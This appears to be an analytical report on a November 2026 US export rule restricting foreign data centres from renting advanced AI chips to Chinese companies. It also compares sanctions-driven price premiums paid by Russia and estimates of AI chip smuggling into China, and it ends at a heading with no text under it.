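BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, and the government put the text on public display the next day. It is an interim final rule, so it takes effect before the public has commented on it. Its two main parts cover who uses a data centre's chips and where the chips go.

Sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States now requires a licence if the sender knows the centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies from China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 223 B300s exceed this threshold. A Chinese company could still rent 222 B300s abroad without exceeding it, for about $15 million a year at October's rate. That is a useful amount of computing for a start-up but far too little to train a leading model.

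Law firms describe the threshold differently. WilmerHale counts the computing power that all restricted companies receive at a data centre, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as the amount provided to one such company. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 25 B300s from the same operator, the operator needs a licence under WilmerHale's reading but not Katten's.

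Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between sites, because data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company, but it exempts systems that only recommend products or content. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have never been exported. Chinese companies can therefore still legally rent chips there.

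The second part requires a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the seller reports each transaction monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that some deliveries to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence.

Data centres that already provide a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, so the period ends on 17 February 2027. Licensing took an average of 62 to 76 days in 2025, so even an operator that applied at once might only just get an answer in time.

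Operators that miss the deadline face "future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS would stop them from buying more chips. But BIS also treats switching chips to a forbidden use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips are already installed and the operator didn't import them. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule without a new law.

The rule appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 19 November. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. On 3 December, Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) still described the rule in its original form, and no court challenge had been reported. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* reports that the Chinese government has threatened countermeasures.

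### What it costs lawful operators

Much of the compliance cost comes from checking customers and keeping records. Operators must find out who owns each customer, directly or through other companies, and sellers must obtain information about these checks. If a data centre can't or won't provide this information, the law presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use. Katten advises operators to write audit and termination rights into their contracts and to track how much computing each customer uses. It also advises lenders to check for export control problems before they finance a data centre.

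The monthly reports take more work than counting chips. Each must include the companies involved and their parent companies, the final destination, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026).

Losing tenants is likely to cost operators more than the compliance checks, though it isn't strictly a compliance cost. If an operator with 1,000 B300s hired five people to carry out the checks, at an invented $150,000 each, it would spend $750,000 a year, or about 1.2% of its income at $7.19 per chip-hour. The fall in rent from $7.72 to $7.19 would cost it $4.6 million a year, and three months without tenants would cost it $15.7 million.

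Financing has also become harder. Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026) reports that lenders paused a $480 million loan to Aolani, a Singapore company that planned to serve ByteDance. One bank turned down a $372 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that serves Alibaba. A $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centers, whose customers include ByteDance, was under review.

Some of these costs come from uncertainty that BIS could remove. A cloud company executive told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply for the licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Malaysia has told 117 approved data centre projects to comply.

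The licence requirement should also make diversion more expensive. A front company in Malaysia could previously buy servers without any American official reviewing the order, but now it needs a licence. A front with an American parent company would not have to apply, though. The monthly reports would record its purchases, which may help investigators afterwards but won't stop the shipment.

### The first weeks

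Sellers reacted more strongly than the rule required. Nvidia had Dell, Supermicro and other server makers halt shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, though Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) describes the halt as temporary. Leon, citing CNBC, reports that chip sellers also refused to supply cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese customers. The presumption of knowledge helps explain this, since a seller who can't verify how much capacity a data centre provides to Chinese companies is safer refusing the order. An operator that wants new chips may therefore be unable to rent any capacity to Chinese customers, even though the rule's limit is 222 B300s.

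| Measure | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| B300 server price in China | Steady at about 22 million yuan, after a steep rise | Three resellers |
| B300 rent in China | Up nearly 10% since mid-November | One reseller |
| B300 rent outside China | Down 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19 | Liquid Compute's index |
| Multiyear rents for some advanced chips outside China | Down 30% to 40% in a matter of weeks | The Information, relayed by Goldman Sachs |

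Data centres that had bought chips for Chinese tenants began looking for other customers. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* names no confirmed buyers for the thousands of B300s on offer. Jack Duhamel, president of GPU Mart, an online marketplace for AI hardware, told CNBC that the new rule had directly caused the increase in listings. One company had given the rule as its reason for selling.

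### What opposite price movements show

Several things could raise chip rents in China, but few of them would also make chips cheaper elsewhere. The table shows the effect each should have if nothing else changes.

| Cause | Rents in China | Rents elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Demand grows worldwide | Rise | Rise |
| Demand grows only in China | Rise | Rise if Chinese companies can rent abroad, otherwise unchanged |
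| Enforcement stops more smuggled servers | Rise | Rise if Chinese companies can rent abroad, otherwise unchanged |
| More chips reach the world market | Fall or unchanged | Fall |
| Chinese companies can no longer rent abroad | Rise | Fall |

Only the last cause produces opposite movements by itself, because it removes tenants from foreign data centres and leads some of them to look for chips at home. This explanation also fits well with efforts by operators in Southeast Asia to find American tenants for capacity meant for Chinese companies.

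Two unrelated causes could still produce the same pattern, and foreign rents had other reasons to fall. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the B300 rent fell during October, before BIS announced the rule. Customers may have anticipated the rule, or Nvidia's quota may have reduced Chinese demand first. SpaceX cut its rents around the time that the AI company Anthropic handed back 50,000 H200s, which could have created a surplus without any change in the law. Liquid Compute also benefits from attention to price swings, because it wants to attract buyers and sellers to its exchange.

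Other evidence suggests that the surplus was small or local. According to Freedom Bunker, the GPU rental indices on Bloomberg's terminals had not fallen. Stan cites a report in the Taiwanese newspaper China Times that new B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, which would be odd in a general glut. That wait is also far longer than the 4 to 8 weeks smugglers promised in September, so some lawful buyers may have been waiting longer than buyers in Shenzhen.

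The evidence from China is even weaker, because the 10% rise in rents comes from one reseller. If he is right, rents in China rose about 18% relative to rents abroad in a few weeks (1.10 / 0.93 = 1.18). That would be a noticeable effect for a rule whose transition period had barely begun. But the drop in foreign rents could be temporary, because operators in a hurry may accept low offers and then find permanent tenants in other countries.

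The gap also makes smuggling more profitable. Freedom Bunker estimates that a single chip is worth $225,000 to $280,000 more in China than in the United States. Many of the B300s that lost their Chinese renters are in countries that smugglers already use. Selling one locally to a middleman now requires an American licence, but an owner who needs money may risk selling without one. If enough of these chips are smuggled into China, prices there will fall even though the rule against renting still works.

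## What Russia pays for controlled goods

Most reported prices for diverted AI chips come from sellers, but researchers can use customs records for the goods that Western countries have barred from Russia since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. These records show that the price of controlled goods from China rose about 72% more for Russia than for other buyers between 2021 and 2024.

It is less certain how much of this increase the controls caused, because the records don't show whether Russia kept buying goods of the same quality. Most of the goods are also very different from AI chips, and Chinese factories make many of them. The AI servers that an Indian company sent to Russia in 2024 are a closer match. They cost about $260,000 to $270,000 each, which may have been hardly more than the American price.

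### From customs records to prices

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so Korhonen and Simola (2024) used export data from Russia's largest trading partners. Economists call such data mirror statistics, because a country's exports to Russia should match Russia's imports from that country.

An export record gives the type of goods, their total value and their quantity, as a number of items or a weight. Dividing the value by the quantity gives a unit price. For example, Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021, but the volume fell by 13%, so the unit price doubled (1.76 / 0.87 = 2.02).

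Bearings could have become more expensive for everyone, so the last step is to compare Russia with other buyers. Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, did this for the Bank of Finland's Institute for Emerging Economies. They found that controlled goods became more expensive for Russia even when they came from countries that had imposed no sanctions. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* gives the main figures. Chinese prices rose by 87% for Russia and by 9% for other countries, so the increase for Russia relative to other buyers was

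1.87 / 1.09 − 1 = 72%

If Russian buyers paid the same as everyone else in 2021, their premium in 2024 was 72%. If they already paid more in 2021, their 2024 premium was higher, but the controls can explain only the increase since 2021.

Korhonen and Simola also compared controlled goods with other goods sold to Russia. In data from 14 exporting countries, controlled goods became 75% more expensive on average, while the price of other goods didn't change. Turkish exporters raised their prices for controlled goods by 25% to 55% relative to their other exports. Press accounts of these averages don't give margins of error.

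For China, this second comparison gives a smaller effect than 72%. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) reports that prices of controlled Chinese goods rose 40% to 60% more than those of other products. The gap between this range and 72% suggests that Russia also had to pay more for uncontrolled Chinese goods, perhaps because payments had become difficult. The 40% to 60% range is therefore probably the better estimate of how much the controls themselves added to prices.

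### A premium of 300% or less than 50%

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), published by the Kyiv School of Economics in July 2026, measures how much more Russia pays than other buyers at a given time, rather than how much prices have changed. It covers the 50 types of "common high priority" goods that Russia most needs for its weapons. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate each product's monthly unit price for Russia and for the rest of the world, and give more weight to products sold in larger quantities. To limit the effect of errors, they cap prices at the 90th percentile.

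*Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) finds that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300% more than China's other customers did, or about four times the price. Counting all its suppliers, Russia's premium over the world market price was below 50% for most of the war. That premium also fell during 2025, though Risinger and Hilgenstock consider the fall provisional.

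These results use different reference prices, so they are compatible even though China supplies about three-quarters of the goods. Suppose China sells a part to most countries for $1 and to Russia for $4, while German and Japanese versions raise the world average to $3. Russia pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world average. Russia's other suppliers lower the overall premium further. For wireless equipment and similar electronics, they charge Russia less than the world price.

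A low overall premium can hide a loss of quality. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a study for the French research institute CEPII, found that before the invasion, products from countries that later imposed sanctions cost Russia 78% more on average than the same types of product from elsewhere. A Russian factory that replaces a German part with a cheaper Chinese one may pay less than before, even if it pays far more for the Chinese part than a factory in Brazil would.

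The 300% also includes a premium that Russia already paid China in 2021. Risinger and Hilgenstock suggest that Russian industry may have wanted better goods, bought too little to get a discount, or had a weak bargaining position. If the premium was 133% in 2021, a rise to 300% by 2025 would match the 72% increase that Korhonen and Simola measured, because 4 / 2.33 is 1.72. The two studies cover different goods and years, so the match shows only that their results need not conflict.

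The premium on Chinese goods varies widely by type. For computer-controlled machine tools, it was modest before the war and settled near 300% in 2025. Russia used to buy most of these machines from countries that now refuse to sell them, and it is too small a customer to bargain with the Chinese makers. Integrated circuits, which include processors, are in one of the two groups with the smallest premiums.

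Officials have given rougher figures for semiconductors. The European Commission's *Statement on the fourth Sanctions Coordinators Forum* reported in September 2024 that Russia was paying over 130% more for them than before the invasion, and over 300% more for machine tools bought through China and Turkey. The EU's sanctions envoy, O'Sullivan, has written that component prices rose by 30% for the Russian war industry. The Commission compared prices with what Russia itself paid earlier, so its semiconductor figure includes any worldwide rise in chip prices. The Commission and O'Sullivan both have an interest in showing that sanctions work.

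### Better goods or higher prices

A customs category can contain very different products, so its unit price can rise when the mix of products changes, even if no seller charges more. For example, phone chargers and industrial power supplies are both "static converters", one of the 50 types of controlled goods.

Suppose every buyer pays $3 for a charger and $300 for an industrial converter. If 1% of the converters China sells to other countries are industrial, their average price is $5.97. If 4% of those it sells to Russia are industrial, Russia's average is $14.88. In the records, Russia would appear to pay a 149% premium, even though it pays the same price as everyone else for each product.

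A constant difference in the mix would not affect the price increase since 2021, but the mix has probably changed because Russia's weapons factories expanded and lost their Western suppliers. If China now sells them its best bearings in place of German ones, the Chinese unit price rises even if each type of bearing costs the same as before. Simola cites a survey in which Russian companies often described substitutes, especially Chinese ones, as lower in quality. These Chinese goods could be worse than the Western ones they replaced but still better than what China used to sell to Russia.

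Turkish company records help to separate these effects. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2026) uses monthly exports from 2021 to 2023 for each company, product and destination. It compares the change in a company's sales of a product to Russia with the change in its sales to other countries. For sanctioned goods, the value of sales to Russia rose by 39% after the invasion and the quantity by 32%, which implies a price increase of only 5%. For other goods, the price increase was too small to distinguish from zero.

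Corsetti and colleagues' 5% estimate is far below the 25% to 55% that Korhonen and Simola found for Turkey. One reason may be that the 5% covers only companies that sold the same product to Russia before and after the invasion, which excludes more than 8,000 Turkish companies that began exporting there afterwards. The 5% understates what Russian buyers pay if these newcomers charge more for the same goods, while the 25% to 55% overstates it if they sell better goods. Corsetti and colleagues also left out goods that Turkey had imported and re-exported, and their data end a year earlier than Korhonen and Simola's.

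### What happens between the two customs offices

Emlinger and Lefebvre had access to Russian import records and exporters' records up to June 2024. Prices in the Russian records include transport and insurance to Russia, which the exporters' prices leave out. The table gives price increases after the invasion for high-priority goods from countries that did not sanction Russia, relative to the same goods sold elsewhere. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

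| Measure | Increase | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter's price | 45% | 26% to 66% |
| Ratio of border price to exporter's price | 53% | 26% to 87% |
| Price at the Russian border | 122% | 90% to 160% |

The first two increases multiply to give the third. The uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals, because Russia is the only country in the comparison that went to war and came under sanctions. Statistical methods that rely on differences between many countries can't estimate how much one country's prices might have moved for other reasons.

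Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute the gap between the two prices to transport and insurance. But electronics cost little to ship relative to their value, so these costs are unlikely to explain a 53% increase. A middleman may buy goods at the Chinese price and resell them on paper before they reach Russia, in which case only the price recorded in Russia would include his markup. An importer might also show Russian customs an inflated invoice to get money out of the country.

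If middlemen's markups explain much of the gap, studies based on exporters' records understate what controlled goods cost Russia. If false invoices explain it, the border price overstates the cost.

False descriptions can also distort the comparison between controlled and uncontrolled goods. Simola notes that exporters can evade sanctions by declaring goods under an uncontrolled customs code, which officials find hard to check. If an expensive controlled chip were declared as an ordinary part, it would raise the recorded price of ordinary parts, and the controls would seem to raise prices less than they do.

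Some trade doesn't appear in the records. Russia has reported no imports from Armenia or Kyrgyzstan since 2023. The United Arab Emirates, which KSE Institute (2026) lists as an important source of controlled goods for Russia, is missing from KSE's data. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that their data still cover 97% to 98% of Russia's imports of high-priority goods, but the missing trade may include the goods that traders have most reason to hide.

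### Who receives the extra money

Much of the price increase seems to be profit for sellers who face less competition. Emlinger and Lefebvre conclude this because they found that neither transport costs nor re-exported Western goods could explain most of the overall rise. Corsetti and colleagues tested it more directly by comparing the prices the same company charged in different countries, which removes the effect of changes in its production costs. They estimated that profit margins rose by about as much as prices.

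Markups of this kind are scarcity rent. A Chinese company that sells its own bearings to Russia doesn't need false papers or a shell company, and it doesn't risk having goods seized in a foreign port. But it risks American sanctions and may have trouble getting paid, so part of its markup may compensate for those risks. A source close to the Russian government told Reuters that China sometimes "takes advantage" and that "sometimes it's outright robbery", according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia*.

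The timing is only weak evidence that the premium compensates sellers for risk. In December 2023 the US government threatened sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the Chinese premium, but Korhonen and Simola found that the effect on prices seemed to grow over time, possibly because stricter compliance left fewer willing sellers, who could charge more.

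Some of the increase comes from the general difficulty of trading with Russia. In Emlinger and Lefebvre's data, the border price of unsanctioned goods from countries that had not sanctioned Russia rose by 21%. Relative to these goods, the price of high-priority goods from the same countries rose by about 84% (2.23 / 1.21 = 1.84), not the full 122%.

Russian buyers also had to accept worse payment terms, which don't appear in the unit price. Before the invasion, buyers paid in advance for about 18% of exports in the Turkish sample. Among companies that kept selling to Russia, the share of Russian sales paid in advance rose by 6.4 percentage points relative to their sales elsewhere, and by 7.1 points for sanctioned goods. Buyers who pay in advance bear the risk of non-delivery, as in the forward trade in B300 servers.

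### Goods that really were diverted

When a Chinese factory makes a bearing and sells it to Russia, diversion doesn't explain the price. In the Chinese AI market, the bearing is less like a smuggled American chip than a Huawei chip, which Chinese buyers can get lawfully when American chips are unavailable. If Huawei faces little competition, it may be able to charge more, as Chinese machine-tool makers can in Russia. The controls would then raise costs even for companies that never buy a smuggled chip.

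Nobody knows exactly how much of Russia's trade consists of diverted goods. In 2023 O'Sullivan said the EU still had to find out how much of what came from China was made there and how much was re-exported, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU says 70% hi-tech imports killing Ukrainians are reaching Russian military*.

Processors seem more likely than most goods to have been diverted. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that sales from Hong Kong, rather than mainland China, replaced Western sales of processors and some other integrated circuits. They think Western-made chips may still account for most of this trade. Hong Kong's sales are recorded separately from mainland China's, so the low Chinese premium on integrated circuits is weak evidence of what Russia pays for diverted ones.

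Emlinger and Lefebvre looked for signs of re-export in countries such as Armenia and Turkey. They counted a product as re-exported if a country's sales of it to Russia had risen by more than 50% and exceeded a quarter of what the country imported from sanctioning countries. For high-priority goods, the exporter's price rose by 58% for re-exported products and by 43% for others. But the 58% estimate has a 95% interval from −7% to 169%, so it isn't clear that prices rose more for re-exported products than for the others.

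Brand names are a better way to identify diverted goods. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses individual Russian import records from 2016 to 2023, including about 12 million for 2022. It compares Western brands with brands such as Huawei from countries that had not sanctioned Russia, for the same type of product in the same month. Western companies' direct exports fell sharply, and traders in places such as Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates took over part of the trade.

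After the sanctions, the unit prices of Western brands rose almost 20% more than those of other brands. The difference reached about 25% by mid-2023 and then stopped growing. The total increase for Western brands was probably larger, because other brands also became more expensive. If other brands' prices rose by 22%, Emlinger and Lefebvre's average for goods from countries that imposed no sanctions, a further 25% would bring the total increase for Western brands to about 53%.

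This increase seems to come mainly from the indirect route, and Chupilkin and colleagues found fairly similar increases for controlled and uncontrolled types of goods. Before the war, a Western brand often had one main importer in Russia, but many new companies entered the trade after the sanctions, so a few dominant importers probably didn't cause the increase.

Manufacturers' own decisions to leave Russia also affected supply routes and prices. For brands whose owners announced a full withdrawal, the share of sales through traders in countries without sanctions rose by 44 percentage points, compared with 21 points for brands whose owners mostly stayed. Prices also rose more for the brands that withdrew. The same probably applies to AI chips, because a manufacturer that refuses doubtful orders forces buyers to use middlemen even where the law would allow a direct sale.

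### AI servers sent through India

The best evidence on AI hardware comes from shipments by Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai drug company. *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) cites trade records for 1,111 advanced Dell servers that the company sent to Russia between April and August 2024. The 998 servers with available specifications all contained Nvidia H100 chips.

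According to The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia*, the shipments were worth $300 million in total, which is about $270,000 per server. Tom's Hardware's *Indian firms secretly funneled AMD, Nvidia AI GPUs to Russia* gives an average of $260,000. If an H100 server cost $250,000 in the United States that year, the Russian buyers paid a premium of 4% to 8%. If it cost $200,000, the premium was 30% to 35%, and if it cost $300,000, they paid less than Americans did. Grey-market brokers in China were selling similar servers for around $400,000 at the time.

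The price may have been low because the trade was easy. India considered the exports legal, so Shreya didn't need to hide them from Indian customs, and the records list it as the exporter. Shipping documents for more than 800 of the servers gave Malaysia as the country of origin. Russian demand for AI servers was probably also weaker than Chinese demand, which would reduce any scarcity rent.

But $270,000 is the price declared when the servers left India, and Shreya could have declared a false value. The buyers were two Russian trading companies, whose customers may have paid much more. Prices of high-priority goods rose by 53% between exporters and the Russian border. If the price of the servers rose by the same percentage on the way to the final user, each would have cost about $413,000, close to the Chinese price, but no record shows that this happened.

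O'Sullivan said that server shipments from India to Russia stopped after the United States sanctioned the Indian company involved, according to The Odessa Journal's *80% of military components for Russia come through China*. The interruption doesn't appear as a price in customs records, because they include only servers that were shipped. A Russian company that wanted a server afterwards had to find another supplier or do without.

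## How much reaches the buyer despite the cost

A higher price slows AI development in China only if companies there end up with less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that diverted chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, providing about a third of the country's computing power. Prices rose most in 2026, but no published estimate covers that year separately, so it is unclear whether deliveries fell.

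### What $100 million buys

A company that pays an 80% premium from a fixed budget gets 1/1.8, or 56%, of the servers it could have bought at the reference price. But newer servers do more work, so the table shows how many H100-equivalents $100 million would have bought at the prices discussed earlier. It counts a B200 as 2.5 H100s, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does, and counts a B300 the same because its main improvements over the B200 are in memory and four-bit arithmetic.

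| Date | Server | H100-equivalents bought in China | Bought in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | H100 | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| July 2025 | B200 | 4,100–4,800 | 6,100–7,100 |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 3,500 | 4,000 |
| April 2026 | B300 | 1,900 | 3,600 |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | 600 | 2,600–3,300 |

Despite the premium, diverted computing power was much cheaper in late 2025 than in 2024, because the chips had improved faster than their prices rose. By late November 2026, the same money bought over 80% less computing power than in late 2025, at least for a buyer who paid the spot price. American buyers also got less for their money in 2026, but the drop was far smaller.

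### When buyers change what they spend

Few companies have a fixed budget for chips. Their response to a higher price is measured by the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage change in the quantity they buy when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant e and the price is multiplied by r, the quantity is multiplied by r^e and total spending by r^(1 + e). A fixed budget is the case where e is −1.

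| Elasticity | Quantity if the price doubles | Spending | Quantity if the price is five times as high | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 71% | 141% | 45% | 224% |
| −1 | 50% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| −1.5 | 35% | 71% | 9% | 45% |

Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman explained in *The Market for Illegal Goods: The Case of Drugs* (2006) that the effect of enforcement depends on how elastic demand is. When demand is inelastic, meaning that e is between 0 and −1, tougher enforcement reduces the volume of the illegal trade but increases the total amount buyers spend. When demand is elastic, tougher enforcement reduces both.

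There are no good data on the elasticity of demand for AI chips in China, and it probably varies widely between buyers. A leading AI laboratory can't train a large model without chips, so one with rich backers may keep buying at almost any price. According to CNAS, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money "has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on chip shipments. His remarks suggest that DeepSeek would have bought more chips if they had been available, but they don't show how much extra it would have paid.

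Companies that rent out servers are more sensitive to price, because a server is worth only what customers will pay to use it. Start-ups that would run out of money if they paid more are also more price-sensitive. Demand for diverted chips also becomes more elastic when buyers have alternatives. In July 2025, distributors found that the mere expectation of the H20's return noticeably reduced grey-market sales.

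Demand for diverted servers was therefore probably elastic while companies could rent abroad, but demand for total computing power was probably inelastic. A company that bought half as many smuggled servers may have rented the rest of what it needed in Malaysia and lost little computing power. The American rule of November 2026 restricts renting abroad, so further enforcement against smuggling should now raise prices more and reduce the number of diverted servers less, but each server that fails to arrive will be harder to replace.

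### Estimates through 2025

Early estimates of chip diversion were far too low. In 2023, CNAS researchers gave even odds that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled into China in 2024 if there was a concerted effort. Two years later, after several newspaper investigations, their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000.

CNAS got the new figure by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. Reporters had found about 70 sellers and confirmed 25 of them, so CNAS assumed that there were between 38 and 150. It assumed that average sales per seller were between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. CNAS modelled fake cloud companies separately, and drew all these values at random many times to get a range of possible totals.

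Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The first estimate uses indictments and press investigations to track chips diverted from lawful supply chains, and has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second uses an adapted version of CNAS's method to track resale in China, and has a median of 700,000. It allows for larger sales while the H20 was banned, and adds chips that companies smuggled directly for their own use. Averaging the two simulations gives 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

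ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, used CNAS's figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's conversions of the CNAS and ChinaTalk results.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% interval, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
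| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

The three estimates are fairly close, but they all rely on the same newspaper reports and on CNAS's assumptions about sellers, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. They differ partly because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. Epoch AI assumes more H100s and fewer A100s in 2024 than CNAS does, and more of the newest chips in 2025 than ChinaTalk does. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100-equivalents counts every chip diverted in 2024 as an H100, although many were probably A100s.

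According to Epoch AI, the number of diverted chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their total computing power tripled. Smugglers would have delivered far more computing power in 2025 even if they had moved the same number of chips as in 2024.

### The share of diversion that comes to light

Epoch AI's list of known cases totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost 90% of them from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI discounts both because nobody has proved in court how many of the chips reached China. For Megaspeed, it allows a range from zero to 50,000 chips, the number Nvidia could not find in an audit. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

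The larger uncertainty is how much diversion remains undiscovered. Epoch AI assumes that known cases make up about 25% of the total, so its estimate of 530,000 diverted H100-equivalents implies roughly 130,000 in known cases after all the discounts. Keeping the 130,000 fixed and changing only the assumed share gives very different totals.

| Share of diversion detected | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
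|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 |

This covers most of the full diversion simulation's range (180,000 to 1.6 million), so the result depends mainly on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI's report gives two different 90% intervals for that rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note.

The 25% detection rate is based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that detection is easier than interception because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. This is reasonable for large schemes with invoices and employees, but applies less well to someone who carries a few cards across the border. Most of the known volume comes from very large schemes, so the estimate of total smuggling would be too high if small schemes were rare and investigators had already found most of the large ones.

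New cases can change the estimates quickly. The Supermicro prosecution alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. In November 2026 The Information reported that Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, had helped move about 240,000 banned chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that Reuters could not verify this. If the allegation is true and mostly separate from the known cases, these chips would almost double the total on Epoch AI's list. But some of them may be ones that Megaspeed imported.

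### Trade records and electricity

Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on sellers or a detection rate. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of eight-GPU servers at $300,000 to $400,000 each, it would represent 8,000 to 10,700 servers, or 64,000 to 85,000 chips.

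That is 14% to 18% of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for those two years, through just one route. The servers plausibly appear only in China's records because middlemen had to hide the shipments from Malaysian and American officials but could import them openly into China. The gap leaves out servers that middlemen declared as something else on arrival, but it could include ordinary servers, or goods that passed through Malaysia without counting as its exports.

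C4ADS documented 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth only $13.4 million in total. It counted only restricted chips that the records named explicitly, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The $13.4 million is a documented minimum, so it doesn't conflict with estimates in the billions.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gives the highest figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeats its claim that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* divides this by the chips' rated power and gets 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. That would be 2.1 to 3.75 million H100-equivalents, above the top of Epoch AI's range.

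But the 1.5 gigawatts may include power for the rest of each server and for cooling. If so, each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, and 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 1.1 million of them, which is within Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis's total also extends into 2026.

Nvidia, by contrast, said in October 2026 that recent court cases showed diversion of "less than one half of one percent" and called this a drop in the bucket, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Court cases cover only the diversion that prosecutors have found. The share also depends on the comparison, since Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 3% of the world's AI computing power but a third of China's.

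### How much computing power depends on diversion

ChinaTalk also estimated the computing power that Chinese companies get from other sources. Its total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese AI models seem to need, was almost the same.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
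| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 460,000 | 16% |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 16% |

These shares limit how much a higher smuggling cost can reduce China's computing power. If diverted chips had cost twice as much all along, China would have about 5% less computing power at a price elasticity of demand of −0.5 and 10% less at −1.5, assuming buyers replaced none of the missing chips. If diverted chips make up a third of the computing power inside China, as Epoch AI estimates, computing power there would be 10% to 22% lower.

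The controls have a larger effect if one counts the chips that Chinese companies would have bought lawfully. When the United States agreed to license the H200, Chinese companies ordered more than two million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers delivered about 280,000 chips in 2025, so diversion seems to have met a small part of the demand at lawful prices. Companies may have ordered more than they needed because they expected to receive only part of their orders. But even half of the H200s ordered would provide more computing power than Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in two years.

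Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS studies, estimates that only about 40,000 of the H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. The Chinese government caused most of that shortfall, so the shortfall shows how much demand smugglers left unmet rather than how well American controls work.

### Whether deliveries fell in 2026

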